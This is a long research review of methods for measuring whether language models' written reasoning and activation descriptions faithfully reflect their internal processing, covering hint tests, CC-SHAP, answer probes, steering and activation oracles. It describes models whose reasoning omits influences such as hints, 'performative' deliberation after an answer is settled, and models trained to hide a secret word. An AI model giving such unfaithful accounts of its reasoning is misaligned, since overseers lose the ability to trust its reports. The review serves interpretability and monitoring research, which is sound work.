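Passing is also probably not always necessary. An accurate explanation can fail the word-insertion test if the inserted word affected the output through another part of the sentence, and a chain of thought can fail a hint test because it is incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

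### CC-SHAP

As an alternative, Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which measures whether the model relies on the same parts of the input for its answer as for its explanation. They start with the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each input token $j$, here its contribution to the probability of the answer. They then divide by the total size of all the contributions:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

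They do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $C(P)$, and another for the explanation, $C(E)$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose that only three words of the film review matter, and that their contributions to "positive" are 0.6 for "superb", −0.2 for "thin" and 0.2 for "acting". If their contributions to the explanation are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If the explanation is mostly about the thin plot, so that the contributions are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, CC-SHAP is −0.08.

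CC-SHAP gives a graded score and doesn't require anyone to decide whether an explanation mentions a hint. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings, but still describe it as a measure of self-consistency. It may not get much closer, because the Shapley values are computed by hiding parts of the input and recording the output probabilities. The score can also reflect how an explanation is worded. An explanation that quotes "thin" will depend heavily on that word because the model copies it from the input, even if the explanation correctly says that the word hardly mattered.

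The results give some reason for caution. When the models reasoned about which of two sentences violated common sense, GPT-2 had the highest CC-SHAP score of all 11 models, 0.35, although its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. GPT-2 may have used the input in similar ways for its answers and explanations, but neither had much to do with the task.

### The reply from Siegel and colleagues

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reject the label of self-consistency for faithfulness tests. They argue that if changing part of an input changes the model's output probabilities, the model's process depends on that part in that context. Researchers can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They also argue that tests that look inside the model are not automatically better. They cite a method for detecting what a model knows from its activations.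 Later work found that this method often picked up unrelated features.

They do think the word-insertion test needs fixing. A model could pass it every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would always contain the inserted word. The test also measures only whether the answer changes, so an insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

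Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the effect of an insertion by the *total variation distance* between the output probabilities before it, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

In one example, Llama 2 70B judges the statement "The horses are scrawny" against a caption describing three people in a carriage with four horses. It assigns a probability of 75.0% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction." Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the caption changes these to 4.9% and 94.4%. "Entailment" stays at 0.1%, so the distance is (0.701 + 0.708)/2, or about 0.70. The new explanation, that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny, includes the inserted word.

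Their measure, the *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT), is the correlation over many insertions between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. Repeating the input no longer helps, because a model that mentions every word gives no indication of which ones mattered. The change affects the conclusions, as the results for Llama 2 70B show:

| Task | Answer changed, word not mentioned (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
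|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for the commonsense questions score best under the old measure and worst under the new one. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

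### What each side establishes

Siegel and colleagues are right that these tests can reveal a fact about the model. An insertion test, like the deletion tests of attribution scores, is a fair test of the narrow claim that a word affected the model's output.

Parcalabescu and Frank are right that an explanation can name everything that mattered and still misdescribe what the model did with it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but it computed the sum differently. A test of *which* inputs matter therefore measures more than "self-consistency", but the term is fair when researchers use the same test to support an account of *how* the model works.

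A positive CCT is also hard to interpret because its baseline of zero assumes that a word's effect on the answer is unrelated to whether the explanation mentions it. Striking words like "joyous" are more likely to change an answer and also more likely to come up in any explanation. A better baseline would be the CCT of explanations that a different model wrote for the same answers, like the substitutes that Mayne and colleagues used.

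### One hint, four outcomes

Suppose a model calls our film review positive, and we then add the hint "A professor of film studies thinks this review is negative." The model might now reason in any of these ways:

| | Mentions the professor | Does not mention the professor |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to "negative" | "The professor reads it as negative, and I defer to that." | "The complaint about the plot comes first, so it carries more weight." |
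| Answer stays "positive" | "The professor reads it as negative, but the praise is stronger." | "The praise is stronger than the complaint." |

If the answer changes and the reasoning mentions the professor, the text has correctly reported an influence, provided the change was not due to chance. But a mention is weaker evidence than a statement that the model is deferring to the professor, because the model could have written that the professor's view was irrelevant and then argued for "negative" on other grounds. A phrase search would count that as a mention even though it misreports the influence. Even an accurate mention does not show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

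If the answer changes and the reasoning does not mention the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. This is a failure for someone who reads chains of thought to catch such influences. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the omission may show only that the reasoning is incomplete. The hint may have led the model to give more weight to the plot, which may then have led it to answer "negative".

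They separate these routes by combining inputs and reasoning from different runs. Let $x$ be the review, $x_h$ the review with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote in each case, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. For a single review,

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.05 with the original review and reasoning. If it rises to 0.25 when we add the hint but keep the original reasoning, the direct effect is 0.20. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.60 when we leave out the hint but use the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present, the indirect effect is 0.55. Most of the hint's influence would then have passed through reasoning that never mentions it.

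Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three datasets with hints from a professor. The average indirect effect across questions was clearly different from zero in every case, even though they examined only reasoning that seemed to omit the hint. However, reasoning that ends with "so the review is negative" can easily produce an indirect effect, because the model can copy the conclusion. Lanham and colleagues avoided rewording entire chains for much the same reason. A more informative test would remove the conclusion and measure the effect of the remaining steps.

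Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one in $k$ mentions the hint. For a small Gemma model with the professor hint, this reached about 90% at $k = 16$. They take the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the estimate can only rise as $k$ grows. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%. Their better evidence is that the estimate stayed almost flat for two other kinds of hint, which shows that models mention some influences much more readily than others, though this doesn't help someone who has only one chain of thought to read.

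Hint studies normally discard cases where the answer stays "positive" and the reasoning mentions the professor. The reasoning may be accurate in such a case, since the model may have considered the professor's opinion and rejected it. The answer probabilities would help to check this. If the probability of "positive" fell from 0.90 to 0.55, the opinion had a considerable effect, and reasoning that dismisses it is misleading. If the probability didn't change, the dismissal was correct.

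Finally, if the answer stays the same and the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, there may have been no influence to report. If the answer's probability fell to 0.55, the reasoning would again have omitted an influence that a test based on flipped answers misses. If the probability didn't change, the model was right not to mention the professor, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because a model that never mentions hints would do equally well. To detect such a model, researchers have to compare how often it mentions hints that matter with how often it mentions hints that don't, as the CCT does for inserted words. In Young's data, the hint did not count as influential in about two-thirds of the runs with added text, so those runs did not contribute to the score.

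### A separate reader

Two studies from 2026 try to rely less on the model's own text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. The chain of thought should be *sufficient* to determine the answer, *complete* in capturing whatever in the prompt affects the answer, and *necessary*, meaning that the answer would change without it.

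One test measures sufficiency as the uncertainty about the answer $A$ that remains after a separate reference model $q$ reads the reasoning $C$, which is the entropy $H_q(A \mid C)$. Using the target model instead could make the result circular, since the target might extract something from its own text that no other model could. A separate model removes that problem but not leakage, since entropy will also be low if the reasoning simply states the answer. Low entropy also shows only that the reference model is certain of an answer, which may differ from the target's.

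For necessity, one of their measures compares the target's answer probabilities with and without access to the reasoning:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The researchers obtain the second distribution by blocking the connections that carry information from the reasoning to the answer position. A larger difference should mean that the model depended more on its reasoning.

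They tested the measures on cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer to a graduate-level science question. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so Qwen should have scored higher on the necessity measure, KL-Nec, but it scored lower. The entropy measure ranked the models correctly, and so did gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to the tokens in the prompt and the reasoning. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own.

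KL-Nec may have failed because a model that openly defers to a hint doesn't need its reasoning to do so. The hint is still in the prompt when researchers block the reasoning, so the answer would hardly change, and an honest chain of thought would score as unnecessary. If so, KL-Nec may be measuring necessity correctly, but we shouldn't expect necessity to track honesty about hints. The success of the other measures is also limited evidence, because with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time.

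### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, intervene on the model's activations. They run a model twice on each question, once for a direct answer and once with a chain of thought, and keep the questions where the two answers agree. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the answer position into features, which they treat as concepts. They then remove the features active in both runs from the direct run and measure how much the probability of the answer falls, $\Delta p$.

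Removing the shared features lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen features, even when the changes were the same size. But overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of this effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with about 50% if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore activate similar concepts without those concepts contributing much to the answer. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction between consistency and faithfulness with evidence from inside the models.

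Still, $\Delta p$ does not measure whether the written reasoning is true. It is calculated from the features at the answer position, not the statements in the text, so a chain of thought that gave false reasons for the right answer could score well. Wang and colleagues used software to describe the features in words and found that they can differ from the written reasoning. For a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for translation from Chinese to English, which the quoted reasoning does not mention. More generally, the text omitted some features with large effects and discussed some things that were not among the most active features.

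Researchers could test the written reasoning itself by choosing a concept it names, replacing that concept inside the model, and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to this, but the researchers had found the concept in the model's activations, not in its writing.

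## Does finding the final answer early in the activations show that the written reasoning is unfaithful?

Suppose a model reads the film review, reasons for two paragraphs and answers "positive". Suppose also that a probe can predict that answer from the activations before the model has written any reasoning. If the probe was fitted to the model's own final answers, its success shows only that the answer is predictable at that point. Several studies from 2026 fit their probes this way but conclude, roughly, that the written reasoning did not contribute to the answer.

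### Three predictions of one answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option exam questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

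- An *attention probe* pooled the activations at one layer over all the tokens so far, giving more weight to some tokens than others. They fitted it on randomly chosen opening portions of responses so that it would work at any point.
- For a *forced answer*, they cut the reasoning off, inserted the opening of the final reply and read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D.
- A *monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the option the model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

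On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the monitor lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B a probability over 90% as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative* because it reads like deliberation although the model seems to be confident already. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that they don't mean to accuse models of deception.

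They measured performative reasoning by comparing how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the course of the reasoning:

| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means further text improves both predictions at about the same rate. The measure compares slopes, so a monitor that stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout would also score zero.

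The monitor was also not a no-access baseline, because it was told to avoid solving the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Those instructions are reasonable for finding out what the text reveals. But a reader free to use its own knowledge would probably match DeepSeek-R1's answers on many easy questions without seeing any reasoning.

### What an early success could mean

An early probe could succeed on the film review for at least three reasons. The answer may already be fixed as "positive", whatever the model writes next. Or the answer may be predictable from the question, whether or not the model has determined it yet, because the activations record words like "superb" and the model usually ends up calling such reviews positive. Or the probe may have learned to work out the answer on its own, by combining information in the activations in a way the model does not.

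Four tests would help to tell these apart:

| Test | What it would help to show | Did Boppana and colleagues do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe to another model's activations | Whether the signal is specific to the target model | No |
| Predict the answer from the question's text | How much the question gives away | No |
| Examine cases where the final answer is wrong or differs from an early one | Whether the probe follows the model or the right answer | One worked example, no separate score |
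| Steer along the probe's direction | Whether the model uses what the probe reads | No |

A control probe was fitted to random labels to check that the real probe was not learning the task on its own. The control predicted 28.2% of the model's answers, about chance, compared with 88.0% for the real probe. But a probe can't learn anything about new questions from random labels, so the control would have scored about chance under all three explanations. Transfer to another benchmark is better evidence. The probe fitted on MMLU-Redux predicted 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond, where facts memorised from MMLU would hardly help. However, that figure is an average over the whole response, including late points where the text may already reveal the answer.

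The researchers also counted moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 0.020 such moments per reasoning step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers infer that the moments reflect real uncertainty. But easy questions would produce both a confident probe and fewer of these moments, even if the probe had worked out the answers itself. A close link in time would be more convincing, but whether shifts in the probe's confidence came before or after these moments varied with the model and the questions.

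The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning early, taking its prediction as the answer. They report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Goodfire gives more exact figures for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping early saved 67.7% of tokens on MMLU-Redux while keeping 96.7% of the accuracy, and 33.4% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. These savings are useful whatever the probe detects, but they don't show what it detects, since a probe that solved easy questions itself would save just as many tokens.

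### Why forced answers are only partial support

A forced answer comes from the model itself, so a probe can't have computed it. It shows that the model can already produce the answer at that point, but not that the model had settled on it, because forcing an answer may cause the model to choose one when it would otherwise have continued comparing options.

Agreement between the probe and the forced answers adds less evidence than it seems to, because the researchers score both against the same final answer. Suppose the probe matches the final answer on 85 of 100 questions and the forced answer matches it on 88. The two must agree on at least 73 questions, even if they never both differ from the final answer on the same question. On an easy question, a probe that solved the question independently would agree with the forced answer because both were right.

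Cases where the probe and the forced answer differ are more informative. Early in DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often in these cases, so the model could produce answers that the probe missed. For GPT-OSS on the same questions, the probe was right more often. Interrupting GPT-OSS to force an answer may have disrupted it, or the probe may have been predicting where the reasoning would lead rather than reading an answer the model already had.

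### What the question gives away

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, includes the text baseline that is missing here. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. A predictor that used only the text reached 0.631, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the probe scores do not show that a decision was gradually forming. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976.

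*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows why it helps to probe a second model for comparison. A probe on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model predicted how that model would respond to prompts, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model predicted the larger model's responses with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because the activations of both models reflected how ambiguous the prompts were. The remaining 14 points might reflect something specific to the larger model, though that model may also represent the prompts in more detail.

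When two models usually give the same answers, a probe on either model's activations will predict the answers of both. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), whose probes predict whether an answer is correct, therefore tests them on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The equivalent test for a probe that predicts the final answer would use questions on which, for example, DeepSeek-R1 chooses B and the other model chooses C.

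*MicroLens* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's own final multiplication to activations from earlier layers, so it doesn't require fitting a probe to answers. On one question about a landmark, the lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 27 of 34, well before Gemma-3-4B had written "Australia" in its reasoning. In this case the model evidently worked out the answer from the question, but the result doesn't show whether it then relied on that early answer.

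### Answers that appear late

On some tasks, the final answer does not appear early in the activations. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed models on 12 tasks, including parity, where the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. The models also did no better than guessing when they had to reply without reasoning, which suggests that the probe wasn't just missing an early answer. On simpler tasks, the researchers found early signals, which they describe as a rough gist from pattern matching rather than a plan. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested small Qwen models on school maths problems by forcing them to answer before they had finished reasoning. When forced to answer after the first step, the models were right on less than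 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning, and kept only responses where the model would have been wrong without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. They found that its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

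To test whether the boundary matters causally, they put small errors into 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the errors came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With errors in half of the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the paper's conclusion. When the later sentences were corrupted, the model could still read the intact reasoning up to the boundary, which by construction was enough for the answer. When the earlier sentences were corrupted, everything after them was deleted. Even so, heavy corruption of the later text changed 28% of answers. The result supports the view that the early reasoning helps to produce the answer and much of the rest has little effect on it.

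### Steering towards the other answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used steering to test whether models commit to an answer early. They gave five small Gemma and Qwen models yes-or-no questions and trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. The probes' AUROC was mostly above 0.9 on three of the four tasks. It was between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most.

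They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model reasoned and answered. This flipped more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, so the direction does affect the output. But because they kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, part of the effect may have come from biasing the choice of that word. The steering also often damaged the reasoning. In a sample of 200 wrong answers that it caused, a judge model labeled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

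In another of their experiments, the models leaned towards an answer from the start, but what they read in their own reasoning could still change it. The probes were almost perfect on questions about anachronisms. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2% to 14% of answers, but inserting reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed 52% to 78%.

The results may not carry over to reasoning models. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe also exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The probe could decode the answer early, but there was no sign that the model used it in that form.

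In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with two other reasoning models, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9. Some of that may come from the prompt, since some requests include no tools to call. The strongest steering flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering pushed toward or away from calling a tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

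In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. The steering clearly influenced the decision, but it also changed the reasoning, which may in turn have changed the decision. As in the study by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued throughout the response, so the result doesn't show that the decision came before the model began to write.

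### The conclusion or the next word

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) proposes another explanation for successful answer probes. When a model is about to name an option, its activations must contain the information needed to name it. A probe may therefore be detecting the next option the model will mention, which is sometimes also the final answer.

To distinguish information about the next name from information about the final answer, the researchers used puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate. At that point in Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, one probe predicted the name about to appear with 96.6% accuracy, against a chance level of 23.4%. A probe of the same kind predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, against 18.6%. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activation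 before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues applied the kind of probe used by Boppana and colleagues to Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The probe predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next mention. It beat the baseline by 40 percentage points even before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter, so imminent mentions can't explain all early successes. The models, tasks and probes all differed between the two experiments, and they couldn't determine which difference caused the reversal.

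On 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the right one 11.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the probe was not simply solving the questions. But the figures cover all of the reasoning, including points after the model had named its answer. Most models may also choose some of the same wrong options, which a probe on another model's activations would help to rule out.

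### When a settled answer makes the reasoning unfaithful

As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, a model that settles on its answer first can still give accurate reasons. One of the anachronism questions describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. A model might recognise the problem immediately and only then write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, which would still be the real reason for its answer.

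The "New World Order" response is harder to judge. If DeepSeek-R1 already had the answer, its statement that it needed to recall the term was misleading. Going through the options may not have been, because the prompt told the model to "analyze the question step by step". The response might give readers all they need to understand why B is right, but it shows little about when the model became confident.

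Steering can produce reasoning that looks clearly unfaithful but may not be. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards "yes" on a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered "yes". The steering caused the new answer, but the written reasoning contained a false premise instead of mentioning the steering. However, the steering may have worked by making the model treat Messi as a basketball player, in which case the false premise accurately described how the model reached its answer.

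## Do written descriptions of activations report on the model or on its input?

Cox and colleagues steered a model into writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, but nobody could tell from its text whether the model was also treating him as one internally. Several methods aim to answer this more directly by passing the model's activations to a second language model, the *interpreter*, which describes them or answers questions about them. If the interpreter replied "basketball", it would probably be reading something in the steered model, whereas if it replied "football", it might have recovered only Messi's name from the activations and guessed the sport.

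### From activations to words

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) usually needs no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text and saves the activation at the last token, then runs the interpreter on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one of the interpreter's activations with the saved one. The text the interpreter generates next is the description of the saved activation. This works most easily when the interpreter is a copy of the target, because its layers already process activations of that kind.

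*Latent interpretation tuning* (LIT), from Pan and colleagues, takes the activations of every token at one layer and inserts them into the interpreter's first layer. The interpreter learns to use them by training on questions and answers about activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded this training to about a million examples. Some ask about an instruction the target received, such as what tone to adopt. Others ask a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, or ask for the tokens just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and $v$ is the target's, the oracle continues from

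$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The target's activation therefore contributes only a direction, at a length the oracle can handle.

*Natural-language autoencoders* don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model together. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors,

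$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2,$$

and the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

Chalnev independently developed a similar loop in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026) because there is no dataset of activations paired with correct descriptions. Anthropic gives much the same reason in its introduction to the method. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, they judge it by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it.

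| Method | What the interpreter receives | What its output is scored against |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation and a prompt to complete | Known facts about the subject of the text |
| LIT | All activations at one layer and a question | Known answers to the question |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Instructions, labels and nearby tokens in training; also trained-in secrets in tests |
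| Natural-language autoencoder | One activation | The activation itself |

None of these references is a record of what the target model did with the activation.

### A reader of the text does as well

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* added the missing no-access baseline to a benchmark that earlier work had used for both Patchscopes and LIT. In this benchmark, the interpreter has to supply facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The same model served as target, interpreter and text-only reader.

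| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt per layer of the interpreter and any right answer counted. LIT beat the baseline in some categories, such as athletes' sports for Llama (0.84 against 0.76), and lost in others, such as the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Some of its wins may be due to brevity, because only the first 20 tokens of a reply counted and LIT had learned in training to answer concisely.

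These scores don't prove that the methods ignore information stored in the target model. If the target and the interpreter have both learned a fact, the interpreter gives the same answer whether it reads that fact from the activations or recalls it from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their tests of autoencoders, since a language model given the full input would probably do well on every task. They use the tests only to compare autoencoders, mainly at different stages of training.

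The activations also contain enough of the input text for an interpreter to work from the text alone. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it produced. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama, whose accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six categories, the same as LIT's. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate.

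*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) calls this route *text inversion* and argues that it explains many of the oracles' apparent successes. An oracle is trained mostly to predict tokens near an activation, so it can answer by paraphrasing the text it decodes from that activation. Many of the other answers were too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, oracles gave confident but false details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways but found only marginal gains in capability.

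*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having one model turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another answer from that text alone. The question then can't prompt the first model to invent a suitable answer. But the first model learns by reconstructing the input text, so a correct answer may still report on the input.

### When the two models know different things

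To find out whose knowledge ends up in the answers, the researchers who ran the text-only baseline taught the target model facts that the interpreter lacked. They invented people, gave each a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a board game, and trained the target on biographies of them and interviews with them. In one version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the attributes suited the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, both the names and the attributes were made up. Accuracy for the country of origin with Llama was as follows:

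| Version | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The interpreter was apparently guessing from the names, so LIT's 0.72 doesn't show that it read what the target had learned. When it received activations from a target that had learned shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the shuffled ones. With made-up facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned them.

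They then built a larger set of 200 made-up people and also trained the interpreter on the facts. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was now right 24% of the time and Patchscopes 35%. To see where these answers came from, they went back to a target that had never been trained on the facts, so a faithful interpreter would have had nothing to report. LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%, so accuracy did not depend on whether the target had been trained on the facts.

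Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so an interpreter guessing from the list alone would be right at least 10% of the time on average, and Patchscopes had a chance at every layer. But luck would not explain why removing the target's knowledge made no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues built a version of the shuffled test in their study of activation oracles. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained interpreters. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but more varied training made no clear difference to its accuracy.

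Karvonen and colleagues also argue that low scores may partly reflect how hard the facts are to extract. A linear probe on the earlier study's made-up people averaged only 25%. Karvonen and colleagues' own target models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. An interpreter that can read a target's knowledge may therefore still score zero if the activations don't contain that knowledge in a usable form.

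### A word that appears nowhere in the text

A better test uses information that the interpreter can neither read in the input nor guess. Researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT to help users guess a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues gave these models prompts that didn't mention the word, passed the activations to an oracle and asked it for the secret. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

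In another of their tests, the target followed an encoded secret instruction in its prompt. The oracle's lead was smaller, 59% against 52%, and the evidence is weaker because anyone who can decode the instruction doesn't need the activations. The oracles matched or beat the best methods based on prompting alone on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the secret-word test on four oracles, which were right 17% to 65% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing at random among the 20 words. Every oracle was more accurate when it scored the 20 candidates than when it wrote freely.

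Two other studies use controls that make text inversion an unlikely explanation. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models with different secrets processed the same text, and an interpreter trained only on the original model gave three different answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each secret-keeping model, which should remove much of what the text contributes to both. Descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most models.

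These results are good evidence that a written description can contain information about the target model that is absent from the model's input. Such information may be harder to recover from ordinary models, because training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually readable traces in the activations. To reduce this problem, the original secret-word models were trained on data that was 90% general conversation.

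The interpreter's stated confidence also doesn't show when to trust it. For a model that hid the word "blue", one of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Repeated sampling was more informative, with the right answer appearing in 75% of twenty samples and the wrong one in 10%.

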